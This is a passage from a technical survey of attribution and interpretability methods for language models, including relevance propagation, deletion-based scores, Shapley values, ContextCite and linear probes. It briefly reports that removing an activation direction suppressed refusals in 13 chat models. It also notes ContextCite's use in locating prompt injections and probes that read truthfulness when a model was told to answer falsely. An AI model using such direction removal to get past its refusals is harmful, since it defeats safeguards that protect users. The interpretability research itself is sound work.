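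Only part of that constant comes from B's default weight, which is 0.5 when both scores are zero and accounts for 2.5 of the missing relevance. The other 1.01 is approximation error, because the tangent captures only 0.198 of the true 0.4 rise in B's weight, from 0.5 to 0.9. You et al. name both the default weight and the tangent as sources of error in AttnLRP.

Completeness holds only if the softmax's constant counts as another recipient of relevance. Achtibat and colleagues count it this way and regard relevance as preserved. But the token scores alone no longer add up to the logit, so a shortfall may be a bug or the method working as designed. Sharing the constant equally between the two attention scores would restore the total, but it would give 1.76 to A's score even though A added nothing to the logit.

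The score for Q is also far below 4, the amount the logit would fall without Q. AttnLRP halves relevance at two products on the way to Q, so it gives Q exactly a quarter of the input×gradient score. It has the same problem with saturation, giving Q a score of only 0.02 at q = 3.

Another weakness of halving is that the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of them to zero would remove all 24. You et al. then built two image classifiers with attention but no softmax, which had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The classifiers computed the same function, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

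Assigning relevance to queries and keys does not always improve agreement with leave-one-out scores. In BERT, holding the attention weights fixed matched those scores better than AttnLRP did on one dataset of film reviews and about equally well on another.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) makes the backward calculation explicit. It carries the target's unembedding vector back through the network to obtain an "effective target" at every position and layer. The score of a token, head or neuron is the dot product of its vector with the effective target at that point. The paper writes the backward step as an inverse, f⁻¹, but it works like the transpose in the two-token example. The forward pass multiplied B's embedding by 1.5, and the backward pass also multiplies by 1.5 instead of dividing.

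The published algorithm saves the attention weights, normalised inputs and neuron activations from one forward pass, then applies hand-derived formulas instead of calling automatic differentiation. These formulas are still derivatives of a partly frozen model, so the same scores may come from automatic differentiation or from hand-written rules. "Gradient-based" can therefore describe the software that produced the scores without identifying the kind of explanation.

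At each attention head, LTP gives a weight of 0.5 to the value route and 0.25 each to the query and key routes. The value route keeps the attention weights fixed. For the other two, LTP uses the tangent of the softmax, which measures how much a higher attention score for position j would help the target:

δ_ij = a_ij (v_j − v̄_i) · λ

Here v̄_i is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the current attention weights, and λ is the target carried back through the head's output matrix. Attending more to j helps only if j's value vector supports the target more than the average does. In the routing example, δ is 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.9. Multiplying by ln 9 and by the query weight of 0.25 gives Q a score of 0.49, the same score that AttnLRP gives.

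This agreement arises because AttnLRP's two halvings produce the same weights. Both methods also divide a gated neuron's output equally between its two projections. With default settings, LTP and AttnLRP should therefore give the same scores apart from numerical details, but Jantsch and colleagues did not use AttnLRP as a baseline.

LTP lets users change the weights, and the choice can greatly affect the results. An equal split in the MLPs was close to the best setting for tokens in film reviews, but for components in the name task, giving the gate 90% of the weight raised the combined removal-and-recovery score from 88 to 153. As with UNPACK's equal thirds, nothing in the model determines which weights are right.

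The tangent makes LTP incomplete as well. On 200 factual prompts, the constants absorbed about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer. This would add up to roughly 73% over the 32 layers of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, although Jantsch and colleagues call the proportion per layer small. At the input, they measured a mismatch of 0.73 between the scores and the logit. If this is the gap divided by the logit, as the measure's name suggests, LTP left most of the logit unassigned to any token. Input×gradient had a mismatch of 1.01, about the same as if its scores had summed to zero.

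A ranking of components can still be useful when the total is wrong. Jantsch and colleagues checked LTP's ranking by running exact activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 prompts from the name task. LTP's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the measured effects, and 14 heads appeared in both top-20 lists. Among the heads with a clear causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always matched.

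The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this to about 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is easily changed by noise. That is plausible, but the 0.905 correlation excludes any head that scored highly under LTP and was unimportant under patching. The check also covered only one task and one model, and it tested only attention heads, so it provides no evidence about LTP's scores for neurons.

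## Removing parts of the input and running the model again

Deletion, the other approach that needs no gradients or training, removes part of the input and runs the model again. Everything in the network can then change, including the attention weights and normalisation divisors that DePass freezes. But a token can score zero because something else in the prompt has the same effect on the output.

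### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one part at a time. Suppose a model writes a response R to a question Q after reading a context C, which consists of n sources, such as the sentences of a retrieved article. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of source s_i as

score of s_i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s_i)

This takes n + 1 runs, one with the full context and one for each of the n sources, with that source removed. A score of 0.69 means removing the source halves the probability of the response. A negative score means the source made the response less likely.

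The user first has to choose how to remove tokens. Deleting them shifts later tokens to new positions. Blocking all attention to them hides them equally well but leaves the other positions unchanged. The user can also replace them with a placeholder or other text. In the routing example, deleting token A sends all the attention to B and raises the logit from 9 to 10, so A scores −1. A's value and attention score were already 0, so replacing A with an all-zero vector leaves the logit at 9, and A scores 0.

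The scores also depend on how much text is removed at a time. If the vocabulary splits a name into three pieces, the model may recover the name from any two of them, so each piece will seem unimportant when removed alone. Removing whole sentences or passages avoids this problem but cannot show which word mattered. Scores for large and small units often agree. With Llama 3.1 70B on Hotpot QA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, paragraph scores correlated at 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores.

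Leave-one-out works with any target. To explain one statement in a response, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of that statement given the prompt and everything the model wrote before it. In each run, the user feeds the model the original response and reads off the probabilities, which makes the runs easy to compare. But the original response can repeat information that was deleted from the context. If it has already named Paris, deleting the sentence about Paris from the context may hardly affect the probability of what comes next. Letting the model write a new response avoids this, but the user must then judge whether two differently worded responses mean the same thing.

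Setting q to 0 in the routing example gives Q a score of 4, and removing B gives B a score of 9. The two scores add up to 13, more than the logit of 9, because 4 of the logit's 9 points depend on both tokens and count towards both scores. In the redundancy example, both inputs score 0.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also tested ways to save computation. The first reuses the model's saved keys and values for the text before the removed part, which stay the same because each position depends only on earlier ones. This saves about half the computation without changing the scores. The second scores whole paragraphs, then scores sentences only in the highest-scoring ones. The third uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response. Scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model.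 Combining such methods made attribution more than 300 times faster.

The last two methods can fail in predictable ways. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both may score low in the first round, and the search will discard them before it reaches their sentences. A smaller model may also depend on a document for a fact that the larger model can produce without it.

### Removing groups and Shapley values

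Removing both inputs in the redundancy example lowers f from 1 to 0, an effect that doesn't appear when either is removed alone. In a real prompt, though, the user rarely knows which parts are redundant with each other, and a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three to test.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, combine the results from groups of every size. Let v(S) be the target when only the parts in S are present. With N parts, the score of part i is

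φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This equals the average amount that i adds when the parts enter one at a time, over all possible orders. In the redundancy example, whichever input enters first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each scores 0.5. In the routing example, with A always present, Q adds nothing if it enters before B and 4 if it enters after, so Q scores 2. B adds 9 or 5, so it scores 7. The scores add up to the logit of 9.

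Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the target for all 2^N sets, or more than a million runs for 20 sentences. Most users therefore sample some of the sets or orders. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes KernelSHAP, which fits an additive model to the results by weighted least squares. Its coefficients equal the Shapley values if it uses every set and approximate them if it uses a sample.

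There is some evidence that the extra runs improve the ranking. *SkillShapley* (2026) scored blocks of written instructions for AI agents and then removed the top-ranked blocks. Performance fell fastest with the exact Shapley ranking, faster than with leave-one-out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a case in which three cooperating agents had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. Assuming the third agent added nothing, both sets of scores would result if the first agent alone were worth 6, the second alone 14, and the two together 14. The second agent could then do everything the first did, so leave-one-out would give the first no credit.

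However, a Shapley value alone does not reveal redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models, either of which is enough. Each gets 0.5. Two inputs would also get 0.5 each if the output required both of them, or if each supplied half of it:

| How the output depends on two inputs | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Effect of removing both |
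|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Reporting leave-one-out scores next to Shapley values distinguishes the three cases. Someone pruning a prompt needs this distinction because they can safely drop one of two duplicates but not one of two necessary facts. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares the two kinds of score for pruning and includes an example of leave-one-out failing on redundant text.

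### ContextCite: a linear model fitted to random deletions

ContextCite also uses random subsets, but it fits a simpler model. It includes or excludes each source with equal probability, runs the language model on what remains, and records the probability p of the original response. After repeating this many times, it fits

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

where v_i is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The weights w_i are the scores. The left side is a transformed probability that can take any value, which makes it a better target for a linear model than p, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. ContextCite needs no gradients from the language model, but it isn't training-free, because it fits a new set of weights for every response.

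The fitting method, LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it lets ContextCite use fewer runs than there are sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same approach for single tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the approach on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. The injected text received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

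ContextCite can detect redundant sources because some of its random subsets leave out both copies. A linear model fitted directly to the redundancy example gives each input a weight of 0.5. With three interchangeable inputs, each weight would be 0.25, because the other two are both absent in only a quarter of the subsets. The weights would add up to 0.75 instead of 1, so they are not Shapley values and do not satisfy completeness.

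Each run leaves out half of the sources on average, so a weight describes a source's effect in a partial context, which may differ from its effect in the full one. The linear model also cannot represent an effect that appears only when two sources are present together, and LASSO may give a source a weight of zero even though it has a weak effect.

### ARC-JSD: comparing whole distributions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, went back to removing one sentence at a time. Their method, ARC-JSD, published in May 2025, compares the model's full next-token distributions with and without the sentence. For two distributions P and P′ with average M = (P + P′)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

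JSD(P, P′) = ½ Σ_w P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ_w P′(w) log(P′(w)/M(w))

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1 bit. The score of a sentence adds up the divergences at every token of the fixed response:

score of c_i = Σ_j JSD(P_j with the full context, P_j without c_i)

Suppose the model is choosing between "Paris" and "Rome", and removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.5. The divergence is 0.147 bits. It would also be 0.147 bits if removing the sentence raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. ARC-JSD therefore does not show whether a sentence supported the response or worked against it, whereas a difference in log-probability does.

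Li and colleagues compared ARC-JSD with ContextCite on three question-answering datasets, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). They measured how accurately each method identified the relevant sentence. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Dataset | Questions | Average sentences in the context | ContextCite, 256 runs | ARC-JSD |
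|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 440 | 4.8 | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| Hotpot QA | 1,000 | 51.1 | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 | 56.9% | 70.2% |

ARC-JSD was more accurate than ContextCite in all 12 combinations of model and dataset and up to three times as fast. The speed advantage depends on giving ContextCite 256 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found 32 runs sufficient in their own tests, and at that number ContextCite would need fewer runs than ARC-JSD on the two datasets with longer contexts.

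These results seem to contradict those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that ContextCite matched or outperformed ordinary leave-one-out, but the two teams measured different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed up to five top-scored sources together and also predicted the effects of random deletions, which favors a method that learns from many subsets. In the ARC-JSD tests, a method had to find one sentence. Leave-one-out is well suited to that task because by definition it finds the source whose removal lowers the response's probability most.

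Like leave-one-out, ARC-JSD has difficulty with redundancy. One question asked for the birth date of "the person who was part of Ratata", a Swedish pop group. The sentence with Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64. A sentence naming him as the group's singer scored only 0.11, and another about his solo career after Ratata scored 0.03. Unless the model already had the information that Scocco belonged to the group, it had to get it from the context, but either of these last two sentences could have supplied it. By contrast, for a question about the location of a grocery company's headquarters, the answer combined information from two sentences, which scored 6.73 and 6.14.

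If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest warning that the model used no evidence from the context. Redundant sentences could trigger this warning even when the model did use the context. The published scores also seem to be on a different scale, because the top sentence for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" scored 41.86, and such a short answer could not score that high at a maximum of 1 bit per token. Users should check the scale of their own scores before applying the threshold.

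### How many model calls are necessary

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) proves how many model calls it takes to estimate all the leave-one-out values at once. It replaces the choice between keeping and deleting a token with a number w_i between 0 (keep) and 1 (delete). Raising w_i gradually reduces the attention the token can receive. At w_i = 1 the token has no effect, and the other tokens keep their positions.

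The target is then a smooth function of all the dials, and a Taylor series around the full prompt splits it into terms of increasing degree. The coefficients T⁽¹⁾ contain one number per token, T⁽²⁾ one per pair of tokens, and T⁽ʳ⁾ one per group of r. The function is stable if, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and α(B) is a constant that does not grow with the length of the prompt. In effect, the assumption limits how strongly the response can depend on many tokens at once or on complicated combinations of them.

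For a stable function, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within ε·α(4), with a probability of 99%, using at most on the order of

min(n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε)

calls, where n is the number of tokens. Beyond a certain length, a longer prompt therefore needs no more calls. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if it treats the model as a black box that returns values, gradients and higher derivatives along chosen directions.

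The algorithm runs the model with the dials set in random directions, estimates the Taylor terms from the results, and computes the least certain leave-one-out values exactly. It needs no training, but it uses gradients from backpropagation, so each call takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass. The constants in the proof are also large. With ε = 1/16 and 99% reliability, they imply about 19,500 calls, so the algorithm saves calls only when the prompt has more parts than that.

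Liaw and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. The Taylor coefficients shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires. But the researchers first computed the exact score of the passage with the answer, then kept that passage in the prompt while they estimated the scores of the rest. The test therefore does not show that the model is stable when that passage fades out. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that direct deletion may be faster for 12 passages.

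### When the model already knows the answer

A model can get the same fact from its context and from its training. This is the redundancy example again, with x1 as a passage and x2 as the model's weights, except that the user can't set x2 to 0. Removing the passage doesn't change the output, so the passage scores 0. Shapley values don't help, because the model's knowledge is present in every subset.

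In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (July 2026) examined this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity texts so that they would learn the content. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they wrote a context with three passages from the training texts and three from texts the models had not seen in fine-tuning. They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM searches long contexts using scores like those of leave-one-out, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a comparison of hidden states.

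Each method's ranking of the passages changed after fine-tuning. Agreement between the rankings before and after, weighted towards the top of the list, was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Two random orderings of six passages would have an agreement of about 0.33, so the weakest results were hardly better than chance. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the response's probability, generally fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

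The researchers next used the scores to predict which passages came from the training texts, assuming that removing a passage the model already knew would have little effect. They used only questions that the model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before. The best method was right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and changing the threshold didn't help. A low score can mean that the model already knew the passage or that the passage was irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell these cases apart from the scores.

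Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model's knowledge overlaps with the context, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But if the fine-tuned model would give the same answer without the passage, a score near 0 correctly describes the effect of removing it. That score does not show that the passage fails to support the answer. Someone checking whether a source supports a statement has to read the source or use a separate test. The large changes in ranking are still a concern, although fine-tuning in general could cause some of them. Repeating the comparison after fine-tuning on unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

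### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" leaves "The capital of is". If this makes "Paris" less likely, the broken grammar may be part of the reason, along with the missing country. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same objection to deleting pixels from images. In text, this problem may inflate the scores of small grammatical words, since deleting them breaks the sentence but removes little information.

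One way to address this is to remove larger units. Document search systems routinely give models different sets of passages, so a prompt with one passage missing is still ordinary. Removing a sentence is somewhat riskier, because the next sentence may begin with an "It" that no longer refers to anything. ContextCite removes about half of the context at a time, which leaves it further from normal than removing one sentence would, even though each remaining sentence is intact.

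Another option is to replace the word instead of deleting it. This can produce a natural prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", but the score then depends on the replacement, just as it depends on the baseline in methods that use one.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a single replacement by averaging over every token t′ that could fill the position:

p(R | prompt without t) = Σ_t′ p(R | prompt with t′) · p(t′ | rest of the prompt)

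The second factor gives implausible replacements little weight. It comes from Bayes' rule, which combines how likely t′ is after the earlier text with how likely the later text is after t′. Suppose only "France", "Italy" and "Spain" could fill the gap, each is equally likely, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 after "France" and 0 after the others. The average probability of "Paris" is 0.3, so "France" scores log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10.

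This answers the objection about broken text, but the exact sum needs a run for every token in the vocabulary, or about 152,000 runs per position for Qwen2-7B. The method also gives almost no credit to a token that the rest of the prompt makes certain, because nearly all the weight then falls on the original token. If an earlier sentence had already made clear that the country was France, the word "France" would score close to 0 even if the model had relied on it.

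## Trained probes and tracing their readings to the input

An accurate probe shows that a property, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true, can be read from a model's internal state. Showing that the model also relies on that property takes further evidence.

### Training a linear probe

Hong and colleagues trained truthfulness probes in a typical way. They first collected labelled prompts, half truthful and half untruthful, from CounterFact, which pairs each true fact with a false alternative, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

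They then had to choose where to read the model's state. They used the last token of each prompt, the only position that can draw on the whole prompt, and recorded the residual vector h there at every layer. For each layer they fitted a logistic regression:

p(truthful) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe's reading is w · h + b. The weights also define a direction in the residual stream, and the reading changes only when the component of h along w changes.

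Finally, they tested the probes on new examples. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle and late layers.

A probe's test results are too high if versions of the same fact appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe can memorise the fact. To prevent this when training a probe to detect false premises, Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, wrote 640 prompts about 64 facts and kept all the prompts about each fact in the same set. They also paired each false prompt with a true one that differed only in a name. Choosing the layer by its test accuracy also inflates the result, since one layer out of 32 may do well by luck. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, chose the layer using one kind of question and reported results on another.

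Two probes can be equally accurate and still have very different weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to tell true statements from false ones, varying the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy was always at least 98%. But of the 30 sparse autoencoder features with the most weight in the unpenalized probe, only about four were also in the top 30 for the most heavily penalized probe. A claim about which features a probe relies on can therefore depend on the choice of penalty, which accuracy does not settle.

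### What accuracy shows

A probe may read the property itself or only something that goes along with it. To describe how much its accuracy proves, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let V be the right answer, H the hidden state, Y the model's output and f(H) the probe's prediction. The output and the prediction are both functions of H, so neither can contain more information about V than H does:

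I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; H) and I(V; f(H)) ≤ I(V; H)

A probe's accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on how much information the state contains about the right answer, but no upper bound. Neither inequality relates f(H) to Y, so the accuracy is not evidence of whether the output depends on the property.

### Control tasks, shifted data and removal

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with the model's state. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They trained the same kind of probe on meaningless labels, such as a fixed, random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. They called the gap between the real accuracy and the control accuracy selectivity. If the gap is small, the real accuracy may also come from memorisation. A large gap makes this unlikely, but the probe may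 still have learned something that only correlates with the labels, such as length when the false statements are longer than the true ones.

Ding and Zhang used a simple version of this control, shuffling the labels. Their questions came from CLADDER, a benchmark about whether one thing causes another given some evidence. The probe trained on the real labels scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher than the one trained on shuffled labels.

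To test the probe on shifted data, they trained it only on questions for which the evidence agreed with common sense, then tested it on 80 questions set in fictional worlds where, for instance, smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe that had learned to detect the commonsense answer would get nearly all of these wrong. Their probe got at least 96.9% right in each of eight models, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

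Testing a probe on shifted data can rule out another explanation only if the shift separates that explanation from the property being probed. This shift separates common sense from evidence, but a word such as "prevents" could still predict the answer in both sets of questions. Ding and Zhang therefore added questions with matched wording, and concluded that surface cues had some influence but did not account for the result. If a probe fails on shifted data, the state might still represent the same property in another direction.

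Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether the output depends on the property. The researcher removes the property from the state and lets the model continue. For a direction ŵ of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

Removing a probe's direction makes its reading the same for every input. Because other directions may carry the same property, the researcher trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Tiwari and colleagues report that the 2021 study found no reliable link between a probe's accuracy and how much the removal affected the model's performance.

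A change in the output after removal doesn't prove that the model used the property either, because the same direction may carry other information. Removing a random direction shows whether any removal of that size would have the same effect, but not which information in the original direction was responsible. Ding and Zhang removed the main direction in which Qwen2.5-7B's states for "does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?" differed. Over 30 pairs, this reduced the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

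The 96% may overstate how much the model used the answer to the causal question. LEACE, which erases everything a linear probe could learn about a label, reduced the divergence by only 22%. Most of the 96% may therefore have come from other differences between the paired questions, such as which event came first.

### How a perfect probe can fail to change the output

Suppose a state has two entries, h = (y + n, n), where y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is an unrelated number. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers y exactly, because n cancels. Suppose also that the model's output is the sum of the two entries, y + 2n.

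With y = 1 and n = 3, the state is (4, 3) and the output is 7. Changing y to −1 makes the state (2, 3) and the output 5, so the output depends on y. But adding the probe's weights to the original state gives (5, 2), which raises the reading from 1 to 3 and leaves the output at 7. Removing the probe's direction from the original state gives (3.5, 3.5), and the output is still 7. Both tests would wrongly suggest that the output does not depend on y.

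Training gave the probe a direction that cancels the noise, but moving the state along that direction happens not to change the output. The average states for true and false statements differ by (2, 0), and moving the state along that direction does change the output. The state (3.5, 3.5) also contains y mixed with n, so a second probe could recover part of y. Finding no effect along one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

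### Answers that a probe found and the model did not give

Karim and colleagues looked for the correct answer inside a model after it had answered incorrectly. They gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that set KEY1 to one word (such as "apple") and KEY2 to another (such as "banana"), with 256 tokens of filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. The filler repeated the competing word several times. The model answered correctly in 20% of 800 trials.

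The researchers trained a probe on the final layer using half of the trials, with about 50 possible words as labels. They then tested it on trials from the other half in which the model had named the wrong one of these words. The probe picked the right word 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A probe on the embeddings was right 1.9% of the time, and one halfway through the network was right 8.3% of the time.

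This was the best of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, accuracy fell to 39.0%. In a harder task, the prompt changed the value of one key several times, and the correct answer was the first value. Accuracy on this task was 35.4% with 256 tokens of filler and 12.4% with 512. The probes had only about eight training examples per word, so more data might raise accuracy.

The unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, is also a linear classifier on the final state, so the right word could be read from almost the same vector that gave a wrong word the highest logit. This is good evidence that a model can fail to use information it contains, at least on an artificial task with misleading filler.

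Karim and colleagues also estimated how much information the model left unused. For M equally likely answers and an error rate of ε, Fano's inequality gives a minimum:

I ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε)

With M = 50, the probe's 73.9% accuracy corresponds to 2.32 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The model's own choice among the 50 words was right 25.5% of the time, which corresponds to 0.45 nats. But 0.45 is only a minimum for the information in the output. If a model always replaced each right word with its own wrong word, its accuracy would be zero, but anyone who knew the replacements could recover the right word from the output. The 2.32 also comes only from trials that the model got wrong, so Karim and colleagues treat it as a rough guide. The difference between the two numbers therefore does not prove how much information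 the model left unused.

Repeating the right value every 128 tokens in the filler raised accuracy with 1,024 tokens of filler from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that distance and distraction caused the errors, but each repetition gives the model a new copy of the answer, so the result does not test whether the model could use the information the probe had found. They did not push the state along the probe's direction to see whether the model would then give the right word.

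Ding and Zhang tried to correct wrong answers by moving the model's state up to two standard deviations along the direction they had found, but accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. When they instead replaced the whole state at layer 27 with the state from a similar commonsense question, 24 of 42 wrong answers became right. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so this replacement nearly copies the other question's finished answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could have used the information in its original state.

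### Probe directions that had little effect

Davide and Collovà tested a probe's direction in Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They asked questions in Italian that contained false premises, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of 125 prompts. In 25 of those 29, the correct name was still among the ten most likely words when the researchers converted the late layers' states into vocabulary scores.

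For these 25 prompts, they removed different directions from layers 19 to 29 and regenerated the answers. Removing the direction linked to the false name corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the direction of their false-premise probe also corrected none and changed the text of only three answers.

The probe's accuracy was 0.77 at layer 10, but only about 0.61 in the layers where the researchers removed its direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if they removed the direction at the layer where the probe worked best.

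A more basic problem is that the probe detected whether a premise was false, not which name was right. Removing that signal should make a falsehood harder for the model to detect, so there was little reason to expect that it would restore the correct name. Strengthening the signal would have been a more natural test. By contrast, the direction linked to the false name directly affects the score of the model's next word. The comparison shows that this direction is a better tool for changing the answer, but the model may still use information about whether a premise is false.

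Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran a broader test on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. Xun trained probes on four families of tasks, then pushed the state along each probe's direction. The probes were almost perfect (AUROC of at least 0.99) from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing equally hard in random directions.

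Four of the five exceptions occurred early in training, and in all four the push made the right answer less likely. The fifth was a small improvement in the largest model, and it had disappeared by the next checkpoint. With a cutoff of two standard deviations, about two of 48 combinations should be exceptions by chance, so these five are weak evidence of real effects.

The lack of effect is more informative. No push changed the gap between the logits of the right answer and its closest rival by more than 0.016, which is far too little to matter in practice. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was about 0.03, so the test could have missed effects of that size, but they would hardly matter either. The result applies only to a push at one layer in one direction, and the two-entry example shows how such a push can leave the output unchanged even when the output depends on the property.

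### Probe directions that changed the output

Some directions do control behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v can be a probe's weights or the difference between the average states for two kinds of prompt. In the best-known example, from 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average state for prompts that a model should answer from the average for prompts that it refuses. Removing the resulting direction suppressed refusals in 13 chat models. Barez and colleagues treat such an effect as evidence that the direction influences behaviour. They do not treat it as an explanation of the mechanism, because an intervention can change several features at once or affect the output through an unintended route.

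Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a published method to find a direction for truth at layer 20. This direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it reversed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model used something in that direction.

They then asked which parts of the direction mattered. If a sparse autoencoder's features have directions d_i and activations f_i, the probe's reading is approximately a sum over features:

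w · h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i)

The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, measured by the size of w · d_i. They also ranked them by how sensitive the difference between the "True" and "False" logits was to each feature, measured by the gradient. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer than one.

Next they removed different sets of 16 features. The averages over five runs were:

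| Features removed | Answers reversed | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but reversed half as many answers. It also removed more of the state (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%), so the weaker effect on answers did not come from a smaller intervention. The random features are a less demanding comparison, because most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any given text and removing them changes almost nothing.

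Alignment alone, w · d_i, does poorly because it can be large for an inactive feature. It shares this problem with gradient saliency because it is the gradient of the probe's reading with respect to the feature's activation. Multiplying it by the activation f_i gives input×gradient, which is exact here because the reading is linear. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activation 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reading, while one with alignment 0.3 and activation 4 adds 1.2.

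Removing the features chosen by both alignment and activation reversed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction, and finding those features required no gradients from the model's output. The results indicate that a probe's weights are a poor guide to the features that matter unless one also considers how active the features are. This conclusion is narrower than the study's title, which suggests a sharp divide between what a probe reads and what a model uses.

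The difference between the sets was also smaller on new data. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, features high in both rankings reversed 12.2% of answers, and features high only in the probe's ranking reversed 8.5%.

Removing these features also did not make the model more honest. In a separate count of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that reversed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to have pushed the model towards saying "True" regardless of whether a statement was true.

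### Tracing a truthfulness probe to misleading words

DePass can divide a probe's reading at position i exactly among the input tokens, apart from the constant b:

w · x_i + b = b + Σ_m w · x_{i,m}

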